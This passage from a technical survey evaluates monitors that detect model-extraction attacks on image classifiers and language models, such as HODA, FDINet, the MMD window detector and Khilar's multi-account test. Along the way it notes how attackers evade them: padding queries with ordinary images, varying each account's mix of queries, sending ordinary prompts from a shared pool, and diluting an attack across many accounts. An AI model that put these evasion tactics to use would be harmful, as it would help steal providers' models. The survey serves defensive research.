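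PRADA's result is partly due to the small number of queries, because the original version can't run its test on only 100. VarDetect's result is more informative because 100 queries are enough for it.

The test was less varied than its large number of benign clients makes it look. Their queries came from test data, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so ten thousand clients with 100 queries each used the average test image at least 100 times. The test shows how reliably HODA handles chance differences between samples from one collection, but it includes no customers with different cameras or interests.

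HODA stores eleven four-byte counters per client, or 44 megabytes for a million clients, which is far less than PRADA needs for its stored images. But HODA makes 5 or 11 predictions for every query, depending on how many copies of the model the provider has saved. This takes little compute for a small image classifier, but it could multiply the cost of serving each customer if the model is large.

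An attacker can also pull the histogram back towards normal by adding ordinary images to the queries.

### FDINet: distances at each layer

FDINet needs only the final model. Yao and colleagues observed that attackers explore a wide range of inputs to learn as much as they can, so their queries produce internal features that differ from those of the training images. They call this difference feature distortion, and FDINet measures it at several depths of the network.

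For each class, the provider picks K training images that the model classifies with high confidence. These are the anchor samples, and they represent the centre of the class. When a query x arrives and the model assigns it to class c, FDINet compares its features with those of every anchor in that class. With F_l(x) for the features at layer l and a_j for the j-th anchor, each comparison gives one distance:

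I(l, j) = ‖F_l(x) − F_l(a_j)‖

Yao and colleagues used five layers. With 100 anchors per class for CIFAR-10, each query becomes a list of 500 distances, which they call the feature distortion index. For road signs, faces and skin lesions they used 20 anchors, so the list has 100 entries. Several layers are useful because early ones mostly respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to whole objects. An altered photograph of a truck may produce unusual features in an early layer but ordinary ones in a late layer.

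A small neural network then classifies each list as benign or malicious. It learns from the target model's training images, labeled benign, and from an auxiliary collection of other images, labeled malicious. The client's score is the share of queries in a batch that this network flags. The alarm threshold τ comes from the scores of batches of validation images:

τ = average score + 3 × standard deviation

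On CIFAR-10, the threshold τ was 0.47 for batches of 50, so an alarm required at least 24 flagged queries. On road signs it was 0.77, which required at least 39. The thresholds are this high because the network also flags many honest queries. The average score of benign clients reached about 35% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on road signs. If the provider refused each flagged query instead of waiting for a full batch, honest users of the road-sign model could lose almost half of their answers.

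### What FDINet caught

Yao and colleagues tested FDINet on the same six attacks and four classifiers as PRADA and SEAT. The table shows the share of 50-query batches that FDINet flagged. Each range covers the two attacks of that kind.

| Target model | Altered real images | Surrogate data | Generated images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 90–93% | 80–82% | 98–100% | 2–4% |
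| Road signs | 90% | 96–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | 97% | 84–97% | 100% | 0–0.3% |
| Skin lesions | 93% | 89–90% | 97–100% | 0% |

PRADA flagged nothing at this batch size, and SEAT flagged at most 43% of the batches from any attack. FDINet was weakest against surrogate-data attacks on CIFAR-10, which Yao and colleagues attribute to some overlap between CIFAR-10 and the attackers' image collection, CINIC-10. On road signs, only one of the six attacks produced a good copy. That attack used a generator, and FDINet flagged every batch from it. The correct label was among the copy's top three predictions 93% of the time, compared with 40% or less for the other copies.

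The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is higher than the threshold rule suggests. If the batch scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.1% of benign batches would score more than three standard deviations above the average.

With batches of 500, the false positive rate fell to zero on all four models, but the detection rate did not always improve. It rose from 80–82% to 90–92% for surrogate data on CIFAR-10, but fell from 90% to 80% for one surrogate-data attack on skin lesions. For altered images it stayed between 87% and 96%. If FDINet missed batches only by chance, making them ten times as long would have eliminated nearly all the misses. Some stretches of these attacks must therefore produce reactions in the classifier that resemble those to ordinary queries.

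FDINet can reuse the features that the target model computes while answering a query, so it avoids HODA's repeated predictions. Yao and colleagues report that FDINet processes about 838 queries, presumably per second, on CIFAR-10.

They also ran Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor, with a neural network in place of the decision tree. The monitor gave benign clients a high extraction status, which supports the earlier suspicion that it would cause many false alarms. It gave the two generator-based attacks a very low status, even though one of them produced the best copy of the road-sign model.

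### Help from the attacker's image collection

FDINet describes a defender who doesn't know how the attacker chooses queries. In three of the four tests, however, Yao and colleagues took the auxiliary images and the attacker's surrogate images from the same collection: CINIC-10 for everyday objects, TSRD for road signs and BCN20000 for skin lesions. The two sets had no images in common, but the classifier was still trained on the kind of image that the attacker would send.

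The face model is the exception, since the auxiliary faces came from VGGFace2 and the attacker's from another collection, LFW. FDINet still flagged 84% and 97% of the surrogate-data batches for this model, so it can generalise at least from one collection of faces to another. It also detected the generated images, although the auxiliary collections contained only real photographs.

Schwarzer and colleagues got less favourable results when they independently tested FDINet on a CIFAR-10 classifier against two generator-based attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, counting single queries instead of batches. FDINet flagged all the DisGUIDE queries but also 53% of the honest ones. It flagged 55% of the MAZE queries when they came from one account, and its scores distinguished MAZE queries from honest ones no better than chance.

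If 53% of honest queries are flagged, a batch of 50 honest queries averages 26 or 27 flags, more than the 24 that triggered an alarm in the original test. The provider could apply the three-standard-deviation rule again, which would raise the threshold to about 37 flags. DisGUIDE would still set off the alarm, but MAZE, with about 27 flags per batch, would not. The retest was small, with one run of 200 attack queries and 200 honest ones per attack, and FDINet may have worked badly because of how Schwarzer and colleagues set it up. But a different threshold wouldn't make FDINet detect MAZE in this retest, because the scores didn't separate MAZE's queries from honest ones. FDINet's success against two generators in the original test evidently didn't guarantee success against a third.

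### Grouping accounts that send similar queries

Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack have similar distortion indices, so FDINet looks for attackers with several accounts by comparing accounts in pairs. It first discards accounts that look benign, then applies a t-test to the indices of each remaining pair, u and v:

t = (x̄_u − x̄_v) / (s · √(1/n_u + 1/n_v))

Here x̄ is an account's average index, n is its number of queries and s is the pooled standard deviation. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two accounts had the same true average. When the p-value is above 0.05, FDINet flags the accounts as colluding.

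This reverses the usual logic of the test. A high p-value means that the data don't show a difference, which can also happen because there are too few data. If two accounts had sent only a handful of queries each, the test would tend to classify them as colluders whatever they had sent. With many queries, the test can miss colluders because it detects very small differences. Yao and colleagues gave each account 50,000 queries, enough for a difference of little more than 1% of a standard deviation to count as significant. An attacker might therefore keep accounts from being linked by giving each a slightly different mix of pictures. Even when two colluders draw their queries from the same source, the test will classify them as unrelated 5% of the time.

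In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding, FDINet's accuracy over pairs was above 91% for every attack. It is unclear which pairs this figure covers. The formula for it counts pairs among N clients, and elsewhere in the paper N is the number of accounts the attacker controls. On that reading, the figure is the share of colluding pairs that FDINet recognised, and it leaves out honest clients who were wrongly linked. If the figure instead covers all 4,950 pairs, it is unimpressive, because 20 colluders make up only 190 pairs and a detector that flagged no pairs would be 96% accurate.

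The accounts also sent an unrealistic number of queries. An account that sends 50 queries a day would take almost three years to reach 50,000, and FDINet could already have flagged it after the first 50. The pairwise test is therefore more useful for connecting accounts that are already suspected than for finding an attacker who sends only a few queries from each account.

Similarity also does not prove that one person controls the accounts. FDINet could not reliably tell Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief, because both attackers drew their images from the same collection. Two strangers who use the same public images could therefore look like partners. Honest users can look alike too, as in Khilar's example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems.

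### Whether honest clients resemble the training set

HODA and FDINet both assume that benign clients send images like those in the training set. Tests of detectors usually make the same assumption, because their benign clients send images from the test set, which normally comes from the same source as the training set. *D-ADD* calls this setting "overly idealized", since real users typically don't have such images.

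FDINet's skin-lesion test doesn't show that it would treat an honest clinic differently from an attacker. The attackers who used surrogate data sent pictures from BCN20000, a collection of real skin lesions from a hospital in Barcelona. FDINet flagged about nine in ten of their 50-query batches, which count as successes in the study. But a paying clinic would also send pictures of real skin lesions, taken from its own patients with its own equipment. The test on faces has the same problem. The classifier learned to distinguish one collection of faces from another and then flagged faces from a third, but an honest customer's photographs would also come from a different collection.

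*D-ADD* did test honest clients with unfamiliar images, and its detector still caught at least 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. But unlike HODA and FDINet, that detector adjusts for such images. The tests also set a new threshold for each group of honest clients. A provider that had set its threshold on test images, not knowing that its customers' images were different, would get extra false alarms.

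Even a threshold based on real customers can go out of date. Khilar tested monitors on real chatbot conversations and used the early weeks to set the thresholds, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks. In later weeks without an attack, the alarm went off 12% of the time. Those monitors examine many accounts together, so the figure doesn't apply to a single client's images. But an image service's customers also change, for example, when a new phone camera comes out or a shop adds a new range of products.

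A provider can reduce the problem by using recent traffic from trusted customers to build HODA's normal histogram or to supply benign examples for FDINet's classifier. The detector would then compare each client with actual customers instead of with the training set. However, an attacker among the trusted customers would help define what counts as normal.

The detectors also assume that attackers' images are unlike the training data. *HODA* limits its claim to attackers who have little data resembling the training data. *D-ADD* defends this limit on the grounds that an attacker with enough such data could train a comparable model without any queries. But that attacker would still need labels. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, but labelling medical images takes a specialist's time, and an attacker can get those labels by querying the target model. HODA and FDINet would probably not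 flag the MixMatch attack, for example, which copied a digit classifier by sending ordinary digits. *MISLEADER* (2025) drops the assumption that attackers' queries look unusual, and defends the model without trying to detect attacks.

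## Monitoring windows of language-model traffic

Most detectors for image models depend on data that chatbot traffic lacks. PRADA needs pixel distances and class labels, and HODA needs labels too. A language model usually answers in free text, so there is often no label. Its training data also covers so many subjects that hardly any prompt is out-of-distribution. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that few query detectors exist yet for language models, and that most adapt ideas from older kinds of model.

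Text queries need a new definition of distance. "How do I boil an egg?" and "How do I boil a kettle?" share nearly every word but ask different things, while two people can ask the same thing in different words. Monitors for text therefore compare queries with a sentence encoder, a network that produces similar embeddings for sentences with similar meanings.

Honest use of a language model also varies far more than honest use of an image classifier. Customers of a bird classifier mostly send pictures of birds, while a chatbot's customers may ask for recipes or paste in 2,000 lines of code. An unusual prompt is therefore weak evidence of extraction, and extraction prompts are seldom unusual. Attackers take them from Wikipedia, public question sets or lists of medical questions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tried to identify such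 prompts one at a time with DATE, a detector that learns what normal text looks like by training on sentences with some words replaced. DATE rated an extraction prompt as more unusual than a benign one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues judge queries in windows of 1,500. The queries in a window can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service over a short period. Their detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as VarDetect does for images, but compares the window with past benign traffic instead of the training data. The provider can use any ready-made sentence encoder, so it doesn't have to train a network.

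The provider first embeds a large collection of past benign queries. When a window T is full, the detector draws 20 random batches of 1,500 from this collection, R₁ to R₂₀, and averages the squared MMD between each of them and the window:

score(T) = (1/20) · Σₗ MMD²(Rₗ, T)

The calculation leaves out each query's similarity to itself, so that two batches from the same source score zero on average. It averages four Gaussian kernels, with widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median distance between benign queries.

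The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of benign batches and taking the 95th percentile of the results. The provider doesn't need examples of attacks, but the past queries it uses must be nearly free of them.

Only 0.3% of benign windows exceeded the 95th percentile, rather than the expected 5%, probably because each of the 1,000 comparisons involves a single pair of batches, while a window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch per window, 5.3% of benign windows raised an alarm. Five reference batches were enough to lower this to 0.3%.

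If an attacker's queries make up only part of the window, the signal shrinks with the square of that part. Let ρ be the attacker's share of the queries, P_a the distribution of the attacker's queries and P_b that of benign ones. The expected score is then

ρ² · MMD²(P_a, P_b)

When the attacker sends 5% of the queries in a window, or 75 of 1,500, the score is on average 1/400 of what it would be if every query came from the attack. The random variation in benign scores is roughly inversely proportional to window size. An attacker who halves their share of the queries cuts the average score to about a quarter, so the provider needs windows about four times as long to get an equally clear signal.

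On five of the datasets, when extraction queries made up 10% of a window, the detector caught 94% of windows that held 1,500 queries but only 5% of those that held 100.

### The test on fourteen pairs

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of query collections, each pair having one source of attack queries and one of benign queries. They used 80% of the benign queries as the reference collection and built benign test windows from the rest. The table groups the pairs by attack and shows the share of windows the detector flagged when attack queries made up 5% or 10% of the window.

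| Attacker's queries | Benign queries | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from real chats | 47% | 100% |
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template | The same kind of questions without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text selected to suit the task (4 pairs) | Hate-speech posts, news or film reviews | 28–100% | 99–100% |
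| Random words from Wikipedia (4 pairs) | Film reviews, sentence pairs or reading questions | 65–91% | 100% |
| Whole passages from Wikipedia (4 pairs) | Film reviews, sentence pairs or reading questions | 4–53% | 51–100% |

On average across all fourteen pairs, the detector caught 59% of windows at a 5% share, 94% at 10%, and every window at 25% and above.

The averages don't show how much detection depends on the sources of the attack and benign queries. The detector did worst when the attacker sent Wikipedia passages and the benign queries came from SQuAD or BoolQ, two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. It caught 4% of those windows at a share of 5%. The attack it caught most easily wraps every question in the same instructions, so the detector may have been recognising the template more than the attack.

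The low false positive rate comes from a favourable test. The reference collection and the benign windows are random parts of the same dataset, so the test doesn't include any change in the kind of benign traffic. BoolQ also has only about 16,000 questions, so the 50 benign windows in each run reuse the same few thousand queries and provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests.

The choice of encoder made little difference except at the lowest share, 5%, where detection ranged from 52% to 72% across five encoders. The false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7% with all five.

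### PRADA, SEAT and CAP on text

Liu and colleagues compared their detector with adapted versions of older methods. All the detectors used the same embeddings and windows, with thresholds set from benign traffic.

| Detector | False positive rate | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 50% share | Only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 71% | 83% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
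| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 32% | 65% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| DATE, averaged over the window | 12.5% | 40% | 57% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26% | 35% | 62% | 86% | 95% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 19% | 25% | 58% | 66% | 78% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic, adjusted for how much benign queries vary in each direction. The average distance over a window caught 71% of the most diluted attacks, more than MMD did, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. A stricter threshold would miss some of those attacks, so the higher detection rate doesn't show that this test is more sensitive than MMD.

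The adapted versions in the table lack parts of the methods they are named after. The adapted PRADA computes its nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings and has no growing set for each class, because there are no classes. The adapted SEAT lacks the original's specially trained encoder. It counts the pairs of queries in a window that are more similar than 99% of benign pairs.

The biggest change is that the adapted versions raise an alarm when a score is unusually high or low. The adapted SEAT, for instance, also flags windows with too few similar queries. When Liu and colleagues allowed alarms only in the expected direction, SEAT's detection of windows made up entirely of attack queries fell from 100% to 64%, and CAP's from 100% to 29%. These figures match nine and four of the fourteen pairs. On the remaining pairs, the attackers apparently sent fewer near-duplicates than honest clients,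 or a narrower range of queries, the opposite of what the original methods assume.

Flagging both extremes can make detection worse as the attacker's share of the traffic grows. For one pair of film reviews and Wikipedia passages, PRADA caught 69% of windows when that share was 25%, none at 50% and all of them at 100%. The score evidently moved from one side of the normal range to the other as the share grew, and was within that range at 50%.

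Liu and colleagues also ran the older methods with rules closer to the originals. PRADA flagged 52% of benign streams and 49% of attack streams, and SEAT flagged 14% and 15%, so neither could tell the two apart. These results show that the original rules don't work on text embeddings. The results from the adapted versions show that the same measurements contain some information about attacks once a provider has recalibrated them. Neither set of results measures how well PRADA or SEAT protects an image classifier.

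*Stealing and Defending the Ends of LLMs* (Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) introduced CAP, which measures how widely a client's queries range and alters the answers accordingly. It was not designed to raise an alarm. As Liu and colleagues describe it, CAP protects language models that a provider has adapted to a task by prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of extra inputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. In its designers' tests, CAP reduced the accuracy of the attackers' copies from 86–94% to 51–53%, while legitimate users still got answers that were 79–88% accurate.

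The comparison used only CAP's coverage score and did not alter the model's answers. With rules close to the original, the score flagged 21% of attack streams and 2% of benign ones. These results are poor for a detector, but we can infer little from them about CAP as a defence, because CAP degrades the attacker's copy by altering the answers.

### Prompts from a shared pool

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested the MMD detector, PRADA and SEAT on two further sources of attack queries, using windows of only 50 queries. Liu and Dong, two of the MMD detector's three designers, also worked on the benchmark, so it is not an independent check.

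The first attacker drew 1,000 prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of which were real requests to chatbots. The rest came from public sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The MMD detector flagged none of the 20 windows, and PRADA and SEAT flagged one each. Three other attacks in the benchmark use the same pool and differ only in how they train the copy. A query monitor can't distinguish them from the first attack, so it would probably miss them too.

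The second attacker started with three questions and generated 997 more from templates and the target model's earlier answers. MMD and SEAT flagged every window, while PRADA flagged none.

The false positive rates in this test mean very little because there were only four benign windows, and PRADA's rate of 25% is a single false alarm. The detection results are more informative. Fifty queries can be enough to detect an attacker who generates prompts from a few seeds, but windows made up entirely of attack queries can go undetected when the prompts are ordinary requests. Longer windows might have helped with the first attacker, but only if the pool differs from what the service normally receives.

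### Accounts that move together

Khilar tested monitors on real traffic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The main dataset had about a million English messages sent from 98,331 IP addresses over 56 weeks, and the last 24 weeks were used for testing. Khilar treated each address as one account, although several people can share an address.

To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's accounts with attacker-controlled ones. Together they sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or 33 each, which is typical of the honest accounts, so none stood out by volume. The monitor tested whether the week contained a campaign, with a target of false alarms in 1% of weeks. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign in place but not without it.

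Khilar's main detector looks for groups of accounts whose queries deviate from normal traffic in the same way. It begins by giving each account a fingerprint. For each of many random directions ω in the embedding space, it turns every query into an arrow of length 1, whose angle depends on where the query's embedding φ(x) lies, and adds up the arrows:

ρ(ω) = Σ exp(−i ω · φ(x)), over all of the account's queries x

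The detector adds up the vectors that represent an account's queries. The sum is long if the account keeps returning to one subject, because the vectors point the same way, but scattered queries mostly cancel. The detector then subtracts what an ordinary account with the same number of queries would have produced over the previous four weeks, and rescales the result so that popular subjects don't count as unusual.

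Next, the detector builds a table of the similarities between every pair of accounts' adjusted fingerprints. The table's leading eigenvector gives each account a weight, which is large for accounts that deviate strongly in the same direction. The detector selects the smallest group of accounts whose weights make up half of the total.

Finally, it measures how concentrated this group's queries are at two scales. S₄ measures concentration on a broad subject, and S₀.₅ measures concentration in near-duplicates. Both are 1 for queries drawn independently from normal traffic. The score is

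score = log S₄ − log S₀.₅

Suppose a group of attackers sends many different mathematics problems, so that S₄ is 60 and S₀.₅ is 2. The group's score is log(60/2), or 3.4. A company whose scripts send the same template from several accounts might have an S₄ of 60 and an S₀.₅ of 40, for a score of log(60/40), or 0.4. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of whole past weeks.

The table compares this two-scale test with three others. The whole-week test measures the concentration of all accounts together, and the MMD test is Khilar's version of the one by Liu and colleagues.

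| Campaign | Two-scale test | Whole-week test | MMD test | Per-account tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 93% | 71% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 46% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Real prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 4% | 27% | 0% |
| Real prompts chosen at random | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
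| False alarms, with a target of 1% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The per-account tests failed because 33 mathematics problems in a week could easily come from a student. Combining the results of many such tests using Higher Criticism, a standard statistical method, didn't help.

The two-scale test did much better on mathematics, though its score for the same campaign varied between 79% and 93% over four runs. Khilar then tried the finished design on 17 later weeks that had not been used to develop it. It caught 86% of the mathematics campaigns, and false alarms rose to 1.8%. When it caught a campaign in the main evaluation, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 6 to 16 of the attacker's 50 accounts.

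Khilar designed the two-scale score on the theory that attackers remove near-duplicates from their prompts while honest groups don't, but further experiments contradicted this. Detection fell only from 79% to 73% when attackers sent exact repeats, and rose to 94% when they sent school mathematics problems written by people instead of generated ones. The test seems to respond to any group of accounts that concentrates on a subject rare in normal traffic.

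Honest customers also concentrate their queries. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks, as often as for extraction. The instructions on many subjects had the opposite problem, because they were also part of a campaign but didn't concentrate anywhere.

### The most unusual honest group

Khilar's explanation for these results is that some group of honest users always stands out, because users follow the news, share homework and run scripts. An extraction campaign is visible only if it stands out more than any honest group does that week. A provider can measure this threshold from its own benign traffic, without having seen an attack.

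The barrier becomes absolute when honest groups sometimes send exactly what attackers send. Let π be the probability that a group of honest accounts, in a given week, produces queries with the same statistical pattern as the campaign. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of benign weeks, then

probability of detection ≤ α / π

The monitor can't distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the honest group, so it raises an alarm equally often in both, and every alarm in the second kind of week is false. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the limit on false alarms is 1%, no monitor can catch the campaign in more than 5% of the weeks it runs. A better encoder or statistic helps only if it reveals a difference between the campaign and the honest group.

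### Why the two studies differ

Liu and colleagues caught 94% of windows when attackers sent 10% of the queries and all of them when attackers sent 25%, with almost no false alarms. In Khilar's study, the MMD test caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns and raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, even though the attackers controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts, shares at which Liu and colleagues found detection easy. The attackers may have sent a smaller share of the queries, because a few honest users send many, but this is unlikely to explain the false alarms, which occur in weeks without an attacker.

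The benign data are the more likely cause. The first study draws each benign window at random from the same collection as the reference, while the second uses a new week of real conversations, after users and their interests have changed. Chat data alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since one of the fourteen pairs also used WildChat and the detector still caught every window at a share of 10%. But that pair contained only medical questions, and Liu and colleagues don't describe separating them by date.

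A changing population also limits how much longer windows help. More queries reduce random variation, but not real differences between this month's customers and last month's. A campaign that makes up 0.5% of traffic produces a hundredth of the signal of one that makes up 5%. The provider could compensate with windows about a hundred times as long if the population were stable, but when it changes, the signal may stay smaller than the ordinary week-to-week change however many queries the provider collects.

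When Khilar chose the threshold afterwards so that exactly 1% of benign weeks raised an alarm, the MMD test caught 58% of mathematics campaigns and the two-scale test caught 80%. Over all thresholds, MMD was better than the two-scale test at ranking weeks with a campaign above weeks without one. The main advantage of the two-scale test is that a threshold set on past weeks still works in later ones.

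The two-scale test also failed when attackers made up a small share of accounts. Khilar mixed the same 50 attacking accounts into larger and larger populations, again with thresholds chosen afterwards.

| Accounts in the population | Attacker's share of accounts | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

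When Khilar specified which accounts to score, the 50 accounts as a group still exceeded the threshold in every population. The detector failed in larger populations because it selected other accounts. Detection would be harder still on a service with 100,000 active accounts, where 50 attackers would make up only 0.05% of the total.

The studies' results also apply to accounts with different query volumes. The first study's perfect score on windows containing only attack queries applies to an attacker who sends 1,500 queries from one account, or whose accounts the provider has already linked. One of Khilar's attacking accounts, at 33 queries a week, would need about 45 weeks to fill such a window. Khilar's summary of Anthropic's reports includes real campaigns of both kinds. In the largest, each account sent several hundred queries a day and would have filled a window within a week. In another,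 each of 5,380 accounts sent about six queries a day and would have taken about eight months.

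## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A monitor turns a client's record into a score, and the provider chooses the score that sets off the alarm. Providers have plenty of past traffic but few labelled attacks, so most monitors use a threshold based on benign traffic alone. The choice of benign traffic matters as much as the choice of test, and differences in that traffic probably explain why the MMD test raised many more false alarms for Khilar than for Liu and colleagues.

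### Thresholds from benign traffic

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the most extreme score in a collection of benign traffic. *HODA*, by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, draws 40,000 random sequences of ordinary images and uses the largest distance among them as the threshold. Suppose a provider has n benign scores, and a new honest client's score comes from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new client sets off the alarm with probability 1/(n + 1).

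With 40,000 scores, that probability is 0.0025%. HODA flagged 0.01–0.02% of simulated honest clients. VarDetect, with a threshold set by the same rule, flagged 0.09–0.15%, up to 60 times the theoretical rate. The sequences used to set the threshold weren't independent, because they were all drawn from the same 4,000 test images. The simulated clients drew on 6,000 other images. Reshuffling one set of images shows how much scores vary within that set, but not how much they differ between sets.

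A maximum also depends on a single score, so one strange client in the benign collection can raise the threshold far enough to hide most attacks. A few strange batches hardly affect a percentile, such as the 95th that the MMD detector uses. The provider can choose the percentile based on how many alarms its staff can check. On five of the datasets, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74% to 84% for attacks that made up 5% of a window, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%. A service with a million queries a day fills about 667 windows of 1,500 queries, so a 1.6% rate means about 11 false alarms a day.

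Conformal testing is a general form of these rules. With n past benign scores, a new score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and the provider raises an alarm when p is no greater than α, the false positive rate it will accept. The calculation assumes that the benign scores are independent draws from one distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also points out that p-values calculated from the same past scores depend on one another. If those scores happen to be unusually low, the alarm is too sensitive for every client at once.

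The rate therefore stays within α only on average over the sets of past scores the provider might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the rate for the set the provider has. For example, if the threshold is the highest of 1,000 independent scores, the expected false positive rate is about 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%.

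Khilar's threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores from whole past weeks, either the eight preceding weeks or all earlier ones. Using whole weeks preserves what honest accounts do together, such as following the news. Building artificial benign weeks from randomly chosen accounts loses this shared behavior and makes the threshold too low. In a simulation with strongly clustered honest accounts, sampling accounts at random caused false alarms in 31% of windows for one test and 100% for another, while resampling whole windows kept false alarms to 0.6%.

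The small number of independent weeks limits how low the threshold can be set. With n weeks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 independent weeks, or nearly two years of traffic. Khilar took 40 windows from each week, which gives 320 scores in eight weeks, but windows from the same week are not independent because they share the same news and customers. In one test, 960 benign windows from 24 weeks produced no false alarms. If the windows were independent, the true false-alarm rate would very likely be below 0.3%. Khilar counts each week as one observation instead and puts the upper limit at about 12%.

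### What the rate is a share of

A false positive rate means little until the reader knows what the researchers counted. Juuti and colleagues counted stretches of 50 queries, so a client who sends 6,000 queries faces 120 tests, each with a 0.6% chance of a false alarm on road signs at a threshold of 0.90. If a test has false positive rate f and a client faces it m times, the chance of at least one false alarm is

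1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

provided the tests are independent. For PRADA this comes to 51%, so a rate of 0.6% could mean that half of all busy honest clients get flagged. The table makes the same calculation for other detectors.

| Detector | Reported rate | Unit | Tests in 6,000 queries | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, road signs | 0.6% | Stretch of 50 queries | 120 | 51% |
| FDINet, everyday objects | 2–4% | Batch of 50 queries | 120 | 91–99% |
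| HODA, everyday objects | 0.02% | Client, tested once after 100 queries | 60, if retested every 100 queries | 1.2% |
| MMD detector | 0.3% | Window of 1,500 queries | 4 | 1.2% |

The last column is only an illustration, because one client's tests are not independent. PRADA's list of distances goes back to the client's first query, so a client with an odd list in one stretch will probably have an odd list in the next, and false alarms will fall repeatedly on the same few clients. The road-sign test had 15 simulated clients and five runs of the simulated car, which makes 20 clients if each run counts as one. They produced about 2,400 stretches, so the published false alarm rate of 0.6% amounts to about 15 alarms. These could all have come from one client or each from a different one, so the published rate only establishes that somewhere between 5% and 75% of honest clients were flagged.

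Khilar's detectors check the whole service once a week, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm every two years. But the actual rate on later weeks was nearly 2%, and about a quarter of simulated 16-week periods without a campaign had at least one alarm. Khilar also tested a rule that accumulates evidence over the weeks. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it detects campaigns more slowly.

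Each alarm can also flag many accounts. Multi-outlier selection is a variant that scores up to 20 groups of accounts instead of one. It raised false alarms 2.5% of the time when it monitored whole weekly populations of a few hundred accounts. Khilar estimates that at this rate it would flag about 160 honest accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts.

### How many alarms are right

Even a rate per client doesn't tell the provider how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose a service has 100,000 clients, of whom 20 are extracting the model. The detector catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of 0.3% per client. It flags about 300 of the 99,980 honest clients, so only 20 of its 320 alarms, or 6%, are right. In general, with π for the share of clients who are attackers, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate,

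share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

| False positive rate per client | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 6% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95% |

The detector already catches every attacker, so its detection rate can't be improved. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate has to fall to about 0.02%, the attackers' share of clients. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a provider would have to test about 15,000 independent honest clients without a single false alarm.

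Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Overlooking it is the base-rate fallacy, which *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists among the field's common pitfalls. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still have false positive rates around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. In the example above, even a 0.1% rate would produce five false alarms for every true one.

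The calculation is less discouraging for a large provider under constant attack, because a larger share of alarms will be correct when attackers hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But a provider attacked this often may have few weeks of traffic that it knows to be benign, which it needs to set the threshold.

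An alarm that is right 6% of the time can still be useful if checking an account takes little effort. It cuts the number of accounts to check from 100,000 to 320 without missing an attacker. Pal and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds with alarms of increasing severity, which would let a security team start with the highest-scoring accounts.

### How studies simulate honest clients

These calculations depend on the published rate holding for real customers, but clients simulated with random test images differ only by chance. If each simulated client sends 100 random pictures from ten equally common classes, only about three clients in 10,000 will miss any class. A real customer, such as a bird-watcher, might need only one class.

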